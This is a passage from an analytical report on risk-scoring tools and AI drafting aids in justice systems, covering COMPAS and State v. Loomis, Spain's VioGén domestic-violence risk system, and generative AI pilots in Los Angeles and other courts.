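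Judges may depart from a score because they think it is wrong, because they accept it but care more about the defendant's age, or because they are worried about the next election. Only the first reason is evidence about the tool's accuracy, and the agency would have to ask judges which reason applied.

### Old data after a bail reform

If judges follow a pretrial score, its accuracy matters a great deal, and a bail reform can make it inaccurate. Koepke and Robinson argue in *Danger Ahead* that scores built on data from before a reform overstate risk after it, which is a form of drift. For example, if a county starts sending text reminders and paying for bus travel to court, some people who would have missed their hearings will attend, but the formula is still based on data from years when similar people missed theirs.

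In a hypothetical example, a county builds its tool from data on 2,000 released defendants, half of whom had missed a court date in an earlier case. In that half, 300 people missed court again, compared with 200 in the other half. The tool therefore gives the two groups scores of 30% and 20%, and the county recommends release without bail for anyone who scores below 25%. The county then starts sending court date reminders, which help most with forgetfulness, a more common problem in the group with earlier missed dates. Among the next 2,000 people, 120 in that group and 160 in the other miss court.

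| Invented example | Tool's score | Actual rate after the reform | Score after a uniform correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a court date before | 30% | 12% | 16.8% |
| Never missed one before | 20% | 16% | 11.2% |

Both scores are now too high. Judges who follow the recommendations will require bail from the first group, even though its members are now more likely to appear in court than the people the tool would release.

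The county might try the kind of uniform correction that OxRec's developers made for the Netherlands. The total number of missed dates fell from 500 to 280, so the county would multiply every score by 0.56. Both groups would then qualify for release, but the scores would still rank them in the wrong order. That would matter as soon as the county used the scores to decide who gets the closest supervision. To correct the order, the county would have to retrain the formula on cases from after the reform.

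Those cases may be hard to get because defendants who cannot pay bail stay in jail. The few in the first group who get out may be the ones judges considered most reliable, so their record would make the whole group look safer than it is. Judges who disregard the score and release more people would unintentionally provide the evidence needed to correct the score.

The argument also depends on the kind of reform. Reminders reduce the risk of missed hearings, so the old scores overstate it. Ending money bail could raise that risk for some defendants, who would no longer lose money by staying away. A reform might also free people whom judges used to detain for reasons the formula does not capture, and their scores might understate their risk. A county should therefore test its tool again after any major change to bail, rather than assume that the scores are now too high or too low.

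### The warnings in *State v. Loomis*

Wisconsin's corrections department chose COMPAS as its statewide tool in 2012. It used the tool to help place and supervise offenders and plan their treatment, but sentencing judges also received the scores. The state accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and using a vehicle without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the assessment, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under supervision. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five under supervision.

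Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that the judge could not know what population COMPAS had compared Loomis with, or even whether it was from Wisconsin. The Wisconsin Supreme Court refused him the hearing in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) but limited how courts could use the tool. A judge may not use a COMPAS risk score to decide whether to incarcerate someone or how severe the sentence should be. The score may help a judge decide whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision, but it may not be the determining factor. The judge must also give reasons that support the sentence independently of the score.

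The court also required every presentence report with a COMPAS assessment to list these limits and to give judges five warnings:

- The developer treats its method as a trade secret.
- The scores rely on group data, so they can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS classifies too many minority offenders as high risk.
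- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet completed a validation study on a Wisconsin population. Risk tools also need constant monitoring and re-norming (updating the comparison group).
- The developer intended COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

By then the state had been using COMPAS for about four years without a local validation. The court warned judges about this and let them decide how much weight to give a score, though it could have barred the scores from sentencing until a validation was completed. But a judge can't tell from a warning whether the score in a particular case is too high or too low.

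Studies from other states could not supply the missing evidence. A 2007 review for California's prison department found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's offenders. A 2010 validation study for the same department concluded that COMPAS was reliable, although only the general score, not the violence score, met the usual standard for predictive accuracy. A 2012 New York study found the general score's accuracy satisfactory.

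The evidence on race depended partly on what researchers measured. The news organisation ProPublica studied about 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that COMPAS was more likely to wrongly rate black defendants as high risk than white defendants. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, disputed this. According to Chohlas-Wood, different offence rates can produce that pattern even when the model is not biased, and the evidence of discrimination disappears when researchers test whether people with the same score reoffend at the same rate. He adds that this does not prove discrimination is absent. A revalidation has to state which of these tests it applies, because a tool can pass one and fail the other.

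The Wisconsin Supreme Court recognised that its warnings would become outdated. It said that if someone completed a Wisconsin validation study, the warning should explain the results or drop the caution about the missing study. The court also wrote that jurisdictions must ensure they have the capacity to maintain their tools and monitor their accuracy. It set no interval for either task, so a report writer could keep attaching the 2016 wording for years.

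Some legislatures required courts to use risk scores. Kentucky told sentencing judges to consider a risk and needs assessment, and Ohio told its corrections department to select a single validated tool. But a law requiring the use of a tool, even a validated one, does not by itself require anyone to retest it. As *Judging Risk* points out, criminal justice lacks the detailed regulations, found in other areas of law, that specify what assessment criteria must contain and how peer review must work.

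### Accuracy and influence

It is also unclear how much the score affected Loomis's sentence. At sentencing, the judge told him that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. At a later hearing, the judge said he had used the score only to corroborate his other findings and would have imposed the same sentence without it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted that he had given it little or no weight. The judge may well have been right that the sentence would have been the same, but nobody could check because he had not recorded a decision before seeing the score.

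A validation study would not settle this kind of question. *Public safety assessment* (DeMichele, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2020) tested how accurately a pretrial tool in Kentucky made predictions and whether those predictions differed by race. Such studies are necessary, but a tool can do well in them whether judges follow all of its recommendations or none. In two extreme cases given by Chohlas-Wood, an inaccurate tool may matter little if judges ignore it completely, while a perfectly fair one can do harm if judges use it selectively to justify treating some communities more harshly.

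Agencies can measure a score's influence on decisions as well as its accuracy. The simplest measure is the override rate, broken down by judge and by year. Wisconsin's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with COMPAS in about 10% of cases, so managers can at least compare the actual rate with that figure. But as with OxRec, a low override rate would not show how many decisions the score had changed.

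Virginia's cutoffs allow a better test. Each year, the state could compare the sentences of offenders just above and just below the cutoff for diversion. If the gap shrank towards zero, the recommendation would no longer be affecting those cases, however accurate the score remained. In Kentucky, the median judge refused the default release to about two-thirds of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. An audit that checked only whether those defendants deserved their ratings could still have approved the tool.

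## Spain's police risk score for domestic violence

VioGén is the Spanish interior ministry's system for assessing the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. Police officers seldom change its result, whereas judges in Kentucky and Virginia often went against the scores they were given. The figure usually cited is that officers keep VioGén's result in 95% of cases, though a low override rate does not by itself prove that they defer to the tool.

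The ministry launched VioGén in July 2007. Police have since made almost nine million assessments with it, according to RTVE's *Maslaska defiende que la violencia machista es una "realidad"* (2026), and active cases rose from 55,000 in 2018 to 107,000 in September 2026.

### From the police form to the court

The current rules are in the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), an order from the ministry's security department. The officer who handles the first investigation fills in the VPR (police risk assessment) form. Neither the woman nor anyone else involved may complete it. The officer should compare her account with other sources, such as witnesses, relatives, documents and the man, then mark each risk indicator as present, absent or unknown. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, a summary of an outside audit, describes the score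 as a weighted sum of the answers on 35 indicators.

The software then assigns one of four levels. Officers can raise the level if they see signs of danger that the form doesn't cover, but they cannot lower it. The software doesn't learn from new cases, and its cut-offs stay fixed while it runs.

Each level has compulsory protection measures, in addition to those for the levels below it. Officers repeat the assessment at set intervals with a second form, the VPER. The case numbers in the table come from El Periódico de Ceuta's *La protección policial por violencia de género supera los 103.000 casos activos*. They add up to 103,481, which is 20 more than the newspaper's total.

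| Level | Main protection | Repeat assessment | Active cases, end of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Safety advice, a 24-hour police number, contact by phone or in person | Within 60 days if court measures are in force, otherwise 90 | 87,937 |
| Medium | Occasional checks at home, work and the children's schools | Within 30 days | 14,566 |
| High | Frequent random checks on the man's movements, a request to prosecutors for an electronic tag | Within 7 days | 953 |
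| Extreme | Permanent police protection in person | Within 72 hours | 25 |

The software generates a report that lists each indicator, the officer's answer to it and the resulting risk level, and the police include this report in the file they send to the judge and prosecutor. The report carries an extra warning if the answers point to possible lethal violence or danger to children, or if the man has a record of violence against other women. After a repeat assessment, the police inform the court only if the risk level has gone up.

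A low risk level can affect a woman's protection twice. The judge has it in the file when deciding whether to order the man to stay away. The police may later close a low-risk case if no court measures are in force and the officer sees no objective conditions for another assault. If a judge refuses an order partly because the risk level is low, that refusal helps meet the conditions for closing the case. Before closing it, the police must contact the woman at least once and reassess her risk.

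### What the 95% covers

From 2018, Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, repeatedly offered the ministry a free and confidential internal audit. Eticas says officials welcomed the idea but took no action. In 2021 it decided to audit VioGén from outside with the Ana Bella Foundation, and tried to reverse-engineer the system. Eticas had no access to the relevant data, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute points out.

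The 95% figure comes from this audit, and Eticas concludes from it that an algorithm in effect decides which protection each woman gets. The audit's summary does not give the period, sample or method behind the figure, so it is unclear whether it covers first assessments, repeat assessments or both, and whether the rate has changed since 2007. A rise from 80% to 95%, for example, would suggest growing dependence on the tool.

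The ministry, by contrast, says the officer makes the final decision. Under the 2025 instruction, the officer can agree or disagree with the system, based on the available information and professional experience. The 95% figure describes how officers use that authority, so both accounts can be true. Dolores Morondo Taramundi of the University of Deusto calls the system "semi-automated" in *Prevenzione versus predizione del rischio* (2025), which seems a fair description.

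Spanish officers cannot lower a risk level, so the 95% may include cases in which an officer thought the level was too high but had to keep it. Dutch probation officers, who agreed with OxRec in 78% of cases, had no such restriction. The difference between 78% and 95% is therefore poor evidence that Spanish officers defer more.

Officers also supply the answers on the form. An officer who believes a woman is in danger but expects the software to rate her risk as low could mark a doubtful indicator as present, which might produce the level the officer wanted. The protocol allows the police to redo the form as often as necessary before they send the file to court, within 72 hours, mainly so that they can replace unknown answers. Changing an answer to raise the level would count as accepting the software's score, even though the judgement was the officer's.

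Even a precise acceptance rate would not show how often officers correct risk levels that are too low. In an invented example, police assess 1,000 women, keep the original level for 950 and raise it for 50, which gives an acceptance rate of 95%. If 100 of the original levels were too low, officers missed at least 50 of them. If only 30 were too low, officers could have caught them all, and the other 20 increases would be extra caution or mistakes. They could also have missed all 30 and raised 50 levels that were already right.

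If E levels were too low, at least E − 50 of those errors passed (or zero, if E is below 50), and at most E did (or 950, if E is above 950). Judging the officers requires knowing E and which cases they raised.

### Women killed after a low rating

Public criticism of VioGén usually follows a death. In January 2026, the killing of a 33-year-old woman in Alhaurín el Grande, near Málaga, put the system under scrutiny again because she had a low risk rating, according to La Voz de Galicia's *Bajo la lupa el sistema de protección VioGén* (2026).

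That October the Madrid regional government asked the central government for an urgent review. Partners or former partners had killed eight women in the region in 2025, four of whom were in VioGén with a low rating, according to Infobae's *La mitad de las víctimas de violencia de género en Madrid* (2026). "The system's algorithms do not work," said Miguel Ángel García Martín, the regional minister for justice. In Europa Press' *La Comunidad insta al Gobierno a revisar Viogén*, he also complained that only 132 of the region's 12,851 active cases, or less than 1%, had a high or extreme rating. The actual share is slightly above 1%.

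The region was right to ask for a study of each death, but the fact that half of the victims had a low rating proves little about the algorithm. About 85% of active cases in Spain are rated low risk, so many deaths would fall in that group even if the ratings ranked women's risk well. Suppose 85,000 women have a low rating and 15,000 a higher one, and that men kill 1 in 10,000 of the first group and 5 in 10,000 of the second. The expected deaths are then 8.5 and 7.5, so more than half of the women killed would have had a low rating, even though the risk in the other group was five times as high.

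Protection also skews the death figures. If police guards prevent killings among women with high and extreme ratings, a larger share of the remaining deaths will be among women with low ratings. A fair test would compare the rate of later assaults at each level and account for the protection each woman received. It should include non-fatal assaults, because killings are too rare to test most parts of the form.

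Eticas counted 71 women killed between 2003 and 2021 who had gone to the police but had not been given a risk level that brought protection. VioGén didn't exist until July 2007, so some of these women may never have had a score. Eticas also states that one in seven women who sought police protection in 2021 received it, but that only 3% of victims get a medium rating or higher, which it treats as the threshold for effective protection. These two figures are hard to reconcile and probably refer to different groups.

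Other findings from the audit need a proper test with the ministry's data. Eticas reports that, among women who were later killed, those without children had systematically received lower risk ratings than mothers. An individual officer would be unlikely to notice this pattern. Eticas also claims that the system gives only as many extreme ratings as the state can afford. If the cut-offs between ratings are fixed, the system can't automatically ration extreme ratings from month to month, but officials could still have chosen the cut-offs with the number of available police in mind.

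The ministry's own evidence of success is no stronger. Belén Crego, who runs VioGén, points to a fall of more than 20% in killings since the national statistics began, but they began in 2003, before VioGén. Only 22% of the women killed had filed a complaint, according to RTVE's *Mejoras en el sistema Viogén y más formación en violencia de género* (2026). The police can assess a woman without a complaint if they learn of the violence by other means, and 25% to 30% of new cases now enter the system this way. Even so, the national number of killings depends heavily on men the police have never assessed.

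### How to tell agreement from deference

Researchers can separate the two when they know a score was wrong and can see what people did with it. A software fault at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created such cases. Call screeners there use a risk score to help decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. The software miscalculated inputs about some families' earlier contact with child welfare services, so the screeners sometimes saw a wrong score.

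De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that the screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The screeners did take the tool into account, because their decisions changed after the county introduced it. But they didn't simply defer to it, or they would have followed wrong scores as often as right ones.

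The screeners could look up the correct records, which *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* gives as a reason they could make better decisions than the faulty scores suggested. It also notes that they used experience and outside information to send some low-scoring cases for investigation. But "less likely" means that screeners may still have followed many wrong scores. The result also may not apply to other kinds of error. With OxRec, the answers were correct but the formula was wrong, so an officer had no better record to consult. A Spanish officer knows the woman's circumstances but would have similar difficulty noticing a wrong weight.

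In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2022), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc instead used controlled experiments. They gave people in the Netherlands a prediction, along with signs from other sources that it might be wrong. Some participants believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. If people are especially prone to defer to algorithms, the first group should follow the prediction more often.

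Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no evidence of this in three experiments, the first with 605 participants, the second with 904, and the third with 1,345 civil servants. In the second experiment, however, participants followed advice more readily when it matched stereotypes about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that they were more alert because of a recent scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results in childcare benefit cases.

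These findings are evidence against automation bias, at least in the sense of deferring more to machines than to people. They don't show that officials resist bad advice, since officials may defer equally to an algorithm and an expert. A single experiment also can't reproduce years of routine use, in which an officer sees hundreds of results and seldom has reason to doubt one.

The Spanish ministry could adapt both methods. Specialist officers could rate a random sample of old files without seeing the assigned risk level, which would show how often trained people independently reach the same level. Instructors could put deliberately wrong results into training exercises and count how many officers raise them. Withholding the level in live cases would be much harder to justify, because a woman's immediate protection depends on it.

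### Nearly twenty years of revisions

The ministry has revised VioGén many times. It amended the first protocol of July 2007 later that year and again in 2008 and 2016, and issued a new one in 2019. By then the two forms were at versions 5.0 and 4.1. Separate orders later covered men who abuse one woman after another (2021), cases in which the police struggle to protect the victim (2022), telling women about a man's record (2023) and closing cases (2024).

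In the 2025 instruction, the ministry attributes these changes in general terms to professional experience and to situations that needed a more accurate forecast. Research on killings prompted at least some of the changes. In a research poster, Martinez, Garcia and colleagues reject the assumption that women born outside Spain suffer less repeat violence after a first complaint, at least among women who are eventually killed. They present the H scale, a separate score for homicide risk, as the solution.

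Much of the research came from inside the ministry. *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja* (2018), a ministry book, covers how the two forms were built and validated, as well as later studies of their robustness. Juan José López Ossorio, who co-wrote it, now heads the ministry's studies on gender violence. The ministry did far more testing than the Dutch probation service, which never revalidated OxRec. But Eticas objects that people who helped develop VioGén conducted most of the studies. Their work may be sound, but outsiders would need the data to repeat it.

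#### The 2025 version

The new version consists of a new protocol and a computer platform, VioGén-2, which the government launched in October 2024. The protocol took effect on 30 June 2025 according to the instruction, although the Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática (2025) gave the date as 1 July. The ministry wanted to merge its many orders into one text, meet data protection and cybersecurity requirements, and improve the links with courts, prisons and social services; none of these aims concerned an error in the score.

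The protocol did remove the lowest of the five risk levels, "not appreciated", which Eticas had found in 45% of cases. The ministry said the name seemed to conflict with later events, since some of these women went on to suffer assaults that could be serious. Cases that would have been placed in that level are now rated low risk. The new label is less misleading, but it does not make the scores more accurate. The change also makes trends harder to interpret, because a count of women killed after a low rating will now include some who would previously have been rated "not appreciated". That count may rise even if the tool performs exactly as before.

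#### The revision still to come

In 2026 the team was preparing a larger change to the form itself. In El Periódico's *Violencia digital o agresiones a embarazadas* (2026), López Ossorio said that the team had always recalibrated its instruments but would now make an important change. Some indicators would probably be removed, he said, because they no longer mattered statistically. An official responsible for the tool was therefore describing drift before any outsider had proved a fault. The planned additions included digital violence, attempted strangulation, assaults during pregnancy and threats to kill the children.

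The ministry contracted Crímina, a research centre at the Miguel Hernández University in Elche, to test how well the variables predict violence and whether the risk factors have changed. The centre is also examining whether AI methods improve the algorithm. Crímina's director, Fernando Miró, said in El Español's *VioGén 2.0, el nuevo sistema del Gobierno que 'blinda' a víctimas* (2026) that the ministry had ruled out letting an algorithm decide alone. He expected the five-month project to finish before the summer.

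On 1 December the acting interior minister, Fernando Grande-Marlaska, announced the new model, which will also cover economic control and cruelty to pets. Ministry sources told RTVE that it was still in development. Two days later, *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* (Borraz, 2026) reported that the next government would have to introduce the model, and that the ministry had analysed dozens of killings and attempted killings.

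Such an analysis can reveal warning signs that the old form missed. Without a comparison group, it cannot show how much weight to give them, because the same signs may be common among women who suffer no further violence. Crímina's validation could supply that comparison. The centre is independent of the ministry's own researchers, but it works under a ministry contract, and the ministry decides what to do with its results. An auditor without a ministry contract would need a sample of cases showing the original risk levels, the officers' changes and any later assaults. Eticas had to work without this kind of data.

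## AI drafting and research tools in courts

A Spanish judge can see VioGén's risk level in the police file, but when a judge works from an AI draft, the file normally contains only the finished ruling. In February 2026, the Superior Court of Los Angeles County began testing Learned Hand, a generative AI tool that summarises motions and drafts rulings. Many judges elsewhere already use generative AI that they chose themselves or that a supplier added to their legal research software.

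### The Los Angeles pilot

Los Angeles has the largest trial court in the United States. Learned Hand, the company that makes the tool, said in an announcement that the court has nearly 600 judicial officers and receives about 1.2 million cases a year, or roughly 2,000 for each officer. Shlomo Klapper, a lawyer and former federal law clerk, founded the company in 2024. He argues that courts can't hire enough people to keep up with their work.

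After a judge or staff member uploads the case papers, the software uses language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to organise the record, research the law and draft a document suited to the type of motion. The draft links to its sources, and a process called Deep Verify checks each sentence of an order against the case law it cites. The software can also draw on samples of a judge's writing style, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings*.

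Among other things, the tool drafts tentative rulings, the provisional decisions that many California judges issue before a hearing so that the parties know what to argue about. Six civil judges and their research attorneys (lawyers on the court's staff) have access to it. The pilot covers many civil motions, including requests for summary judgment (a decision without a trial) and for approval of class-action settlements.

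The contract costs about $314,000 and runs until early 2027. The news organisation CalMatters obtained documents about it, and LAist's *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* reprints the full investigation. The contract includes a plan to test the tool in criminal, family and probate cases. The criminal tests cover motions to suppress evidence and requests for relief after a conviction. Nathan Hochman, the county's district attorney, said these motions were his greatest concern, because a mistake could wrongly send someone to prison or let someone off.

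The plan surprised some of the court's judges. At a luncheon in March, the two judges who lead the criminal branch said the tool could one day help with petitions under California's Racial Justice Act, which lets people challenge a conviction or sentence they believe was based on racial bias. A judge who attended recalled them saying the tool could draft tentative decisions on whether to deny a petition or let it proceed. Klapper and David Slayton, the court's chief executive, denied any such plan, but a court spokesperson later confirmed that the contract allows it. Samantha Jessner, the judge who chairs a technology advisory committee, had only recently learned that the tool might be used beyond civil cases. She said ethical limits keep judges out of contract negotiations.

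The court could therefore extend the tool to criminal cases without making a new purchase that would trigger a check. But Slayton said the court would evaluate the tool every quarter and keep it in the civil division until court leaders were comfortable with it. Officials would not describe the criteria for expansion in detail. A spokesperson later said the court holds the tool to the same expectations as law clerks and research attorneys, including accurate research, sound analysis and neutral writing.

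These are sensible qualities to look for, but the court has not disclosed an acceptable error rate or a minimum number of test cases. Suppose the tool makes a serious mistake in 2% of its drafts. Reviewers who checked 50 drafts would have a 36% chance of seeing no serious mistakes, even if they never overlooked one. With 150 drafts, the chance would fall to about 5%. The court could easily approve this tool after a quarterly review of a few dozen motions, and the tool would then make 400 serious mistakes in every 20,000 drafts.

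It is also unclear whether the pilot affects real cases. The court told the Los Angeles Times that judges must review and edit a draft before adopting it as a tentative ruling. Slayton told CalMatters that participants were using the tool to help draft such rulings. But a court spokesperson told CalMatters that the tests used motions judges had already decided, and that the court was "several months, if not years" from implementing such a tool. The contract permits tests on live cases. The court would not say whether plaintiffs knew of any tests on their cases.

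Decided motions are a good place to start because reviewers can compare each draft with the judge's ruling, and nobody's case depends on the result. But the judge made that ruling without the tool, so the comparison does not show how judges behave when they read a draft first. The results may also go out of date because AI companies regularly replace the models Learned Hand relies on. Reviewers could detect the effects of a new model by running the same motions through the tool every quarter.

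### Riverside County and Michigan

The superior court in Riverside County, east of Los Angeles, signed a $10,000 agreement with Learned Hand in the same month. Seven civil and probate attorneys have access and mainly use the tool to draft research memos for judges. They do not use it for tentative rulings. Jason Galkin, the court's chief executive, said the court had no criteria for expanding the tool's use because nobody knew whether it would do so. For now, he wanted to know whether the tool helped staff.

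Emails CalMatters obtained show that the company and the court discussed expansion early on. Klapper proposed starting with one common civil motion and expanding "quickly once we earn our stripes". He asked the court which motions gave it the most trouble. For criminal cases, the court suggested those with the largest records, such as parole revocations and death penalty habeas petitions, in which prisoners challenge their conviction or sentence. Staff have good reason to want help with a huge record, but they are also least likely to notice when a summary of such a record omits something. If Riverside sets an accuracy standard only after its staff have come to depend on the tool, it may adopt whatever accuracy the tool already has.

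The Michigan Supreme Court began earlier and already uses the software in criminal matters. Learned Hand (2025) announced the contract in August 2025, after a pilot in which users compared the tool's work with the court's own from past cases. The announcement gives no error rate or number of cases. According to the Los Angeles Times, the court uses the tool to review applications for permission to appeal. Supreme courts usually refuse such applications, often in a brief order, so if the tool's memo missed a good argument, the order might not reveal it.

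As of early October 2026, neither California court appears to have published an evaluation. If Los Angeles kept to its timetable, it should have completed at least two quarterly reviews by then. The company said it tested for bias and accuracy, but it had not published the results when CalMatters reported on the pilot in May.

### How AI reaches a judge's desk

The Los Angeles court decided to try a particular product. In other courts, AI may come into use without such a decision, because a judge or clerk opens ChatGPT or a supplier adds AI to software the court already uses. By May, 51 of California's superior courts had responded to CalMatters' records requests. About a dozen said they used AI tools from Microsoft or from the legal research providers LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. Some of these courts may have approved the tools individually, while others may have received them as part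 of a product they already had.

The best figures on individual use come from federal judges. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 502 judges, drawn at random from the 1,738 active bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges. Of those surveyed, 112 (22.3%) responded. The response rate ranged from 33.7% among bankruptcy judges to 11.8% among appeals judges, only six of whom replied.

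About 62% of the respondents had used at least one of 12 listed AI tools in their work, but only 22.4% used one daily or weekly. Another 38.4% had never used any of them. The most widely used was the AI research feature in Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database, which 38.4% had tried, followed by ChatGPT with 28.6%. The judges also reported the tasks for which they used AI:

| Task | Share of 110 judges |
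|---|---|
| Legal research | 30.0% |
| Reviewing documents | 15.5% |
| Drafting documents not filed in cases, such as letters | 7.3% |
| Informing decisions | 4.5% |
| Editing documents filed in cases, such as orders | 2.7% |
| Drafting documents filed in cases | 1.8% |
| Making decisions | 1.8% |

Jaitley and colleagues put the overall margin of error at about 9 percentage points, which allows for chance in who was sampled but not for the 390 judges who did not reply. The share of AI users among all the judges sampled would be about 14% if none of those 390 used AI, and about 91% if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but judges with a strong interest in AI may have been more willing to reply, and those who wanted to keep their use private less willing.

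The survey is still better evidence of how common AI use is than a National Center for State Courts report. Every judge who participated in that report used generative AI, but the Center had picked judges known as early adopters, according to Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*. Use has probably grown since December. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) reported in March that federal judges were increasingly trying AI for jury instructions, procedural histories and questions to ask at hearings. One magistrate judge had used it during a hearing to research a question that came up.

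#### Judges who did not count their AI tools

When Jaitley and colleagues asked about tasks, 51% of judges chose "I don't use AI in my work". Fifteen of those judges had just reported using at least one of the listed AI tools for work, including three who did so weekly. Jaitley and colleagues suggest that this was an oversight, or that these judges used the tools too rarely to count them, though the second explanation does not fit the weekly users well. Some judges may instead have seen an AI feature in their research software as part of the software rather than as AI.

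Other answers are consistent with this. One judge who formally prohibited AI in chambers still allowed clerks to use Westlaw's version for legal research. Another mentioned looking at Google's Gemini when it popped up after a search. A court that compiled its register of AI tools by asking judges and staff what they use could easily miss features like these. The supplier's contract and release notes would be a better source.

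Judges may know even less about what their staff do. Almost 40% said others in their chambers used AI for legal research, but some wrote that they did not know whether anyone did. About 24% had no official AI policy for their chambers. Around 61% said that court administrators had not offered AI training or that they weren't sure. Axios' *May (A)I approach the bench?*, published in July 2026, reported that adoption was still outpacing training.

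Some judges had turned to commercial research services because they had no court-approved alternative. One, who used what Westlaw offered, said the judiciary's approved AI tools were "basically nil". Another was waiting for tools that only certain judges and districts could use during a federal pilot. A court that holds back its own tools for testing may therefore lead judges to use tools it has not tested.

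### How a draft can shape a ruling

Only two of the 110 judges said they used AI to make decisions. But AI research and summaries can affect a decision before anyone drafts it, because they influence which cases and facts the judge considers. Learned Hand's links let a reader check the source of a doubtful sentence, but they don't show what a summary left out. If it omits a party's best argument, the reader can find that argument only by reading the full papers, which is the work the tool was supposed to save.

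One judge in the survey had heard from a colleague about a case in which an AI summary of a transcript included a witness who never testified. Someone who knew the case could spot an invented witness quite easily, but would need to read more closely to notice that a summary had left out half of a real witness's evidence.

A draft can also anchor a judge's thinking. An anonymous Los Angeles judge, who was not part of the pilot, told the Los Angeles Times that even a rejected draft has "psychologically" become a reference point for later decisions. The Dutch inspectorate raised the same worry about OxRec, although in that case the probation officer's report at least included the score.

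The Los Angeles and Riverside policies require staff and judges to disclose AI use only if AI wrote a document entirely. Under a literal reading, a judge who changes one sentence of an AI-drafted order need not disclose anything. Slayton said that state rules require judges to consider disclosure but not to disclose. The parties and the appeal court may therefore have no way of knowing that AI supplied the reasoning. In a sentencing case like Eric Loomis's, by contrast, the defence could see that the judge had received a COMPAS score.

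#### The comparison with law clerks

Defending the tool, Los Angeles court spokesman Rob Oftring told the Los Angeles Times that "judicial officers have long been supported by research attorneys and law clerks" and that such help does not replace the judge's independent role. The presiding judge, Sergio Tapia, also said the tool would not compromise the court's independence. The court requires judges to review and edit every tentative ruling before adopting it.

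The comparison has some merit. A clerk's draft does not normally go into the public file either, and Hochman acknowledged that a clerk's suggested ruling can greatly influence a judge who has not yet taken a position. If that is acceptable, critics need to explain why AI help is worse. One reason is that a judge can ask a clerk how they reached a conclusion and, over months, learn what mistakes that clerk tends to make. Another is that a clerk's mistaken view of a rule affects cases in one or a few chambers, while the same mistake in a shared tool could affect cases in hundreds of courtrooms.

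One advantage of a shared tool, as Klapper points out, is that courts can test it for bias more easily than they can test people. For example, they could run the same motion through the tool repeatedly, changing only the parties' names. But this helps only if someone runs the tests and tells the court the results.

Judges can fulfil their duty to review drafts only if they have enough time. Sir Geoffrey Vos, the senior judge who heads civil justice in England and Wales, supports wider use of AI but doubts that judges with heavy workloads would review its output properly. In a lecture in Sydney, he said that if a judge faced 1,000 machine decisions, "economic and time pressures will inevitably lead to judicial approval of the machine's recommendations", according to Legal Cheek's *Public likely to accept AI-made decisions in time, says top judge* (2026). He was making a prediction and cited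 no measured approval rates. His concern still applies to the Los Angeles court, which wants the tool to speed up work, because judges can save more time by checking drafts less carefully.

A court could measure a draft's influence without putting live cases at risk. It could give two groups of judges a previously decided motion that none of them had worked on. One group would get an AI draft granting the motion, and the other would get a draft denying it. If the drafts had no influence, about the same share of judges in each group should grant the motion. A large gap would show that the duty to review was not enough to prevent the drafts from influencing rulings. To monitor real cases, the court would have to keep each draft with the final ruling. Even then, a close match between the two would be as ambiguous as a low override rate.

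### Errors in two federal judges' orders

In 2025, two federal judges, one in Mississippi and one in New Jersey, issued orders with serious errors. They withdrew the orders after lawyers in the cases told them that the orders did not match the case record or the legal authorities. The Law Reporters' *Majority of US Federal Judges Now Use Artificial Intelligence, Study Shows* (2026) reports that both judges later acknowledged, in replies to Senator Charles Grassley, that staff had used AI. The drafts had gone out without the judges' usual checks.

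The lawyers found these errors, not an audit or monitoring system. They had a reason to read closely, and they could compare the orders with documents they already knew. Invented quotations and wrong facts are easy to prove this way. A biased summary or weak reasoning is harder to identify as an AI error, because human judges produce those too. People without lawyers are less likely to spot either kind of error.

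Judges also rely on lawyers to find errors in what the parties file. One judge in the Northwestern survey, whose caseload had varied between 3,500 and 5,500, expected to miss invented cases in a brief unless the opposing lawyer pointed them out. A court that relies on litigants to catch its own AI errors can likewise miss any that litigants don't point out, and those litigants may not know that AI was involved.

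Someone who suspects that a judge let AI decide a case has limited options. In *Phillips v. Parlade*, a litigant sued a Nevada state judge, claiming that she had let AI decide his case entirely. A federal judge dismissed the lawsuit without considering whether the accusation was true, because judges are immune from lawsuits over their judicial decisions. Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* explains that the litigant could still appeal or file a disciplinary complaint. An appeal could correct a bad ruling, but the appeal court would have no particular reason to test any software used to produce it.

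### Who has to review the tools

Under rule 10.430 of the California Rules of Court, a court must adopt a policy before allowing the use of generative AI, and the policy must include a duty to take reasonable steps to check the output. The rule applies to court staff, and to judges when they do work other than deciding cases. Standard 10.80 applies to judges when they decide cases, and it uses advisory language. Slayton described judges as "bound" by the standard, but the standard leaves disclosure to their judgement.

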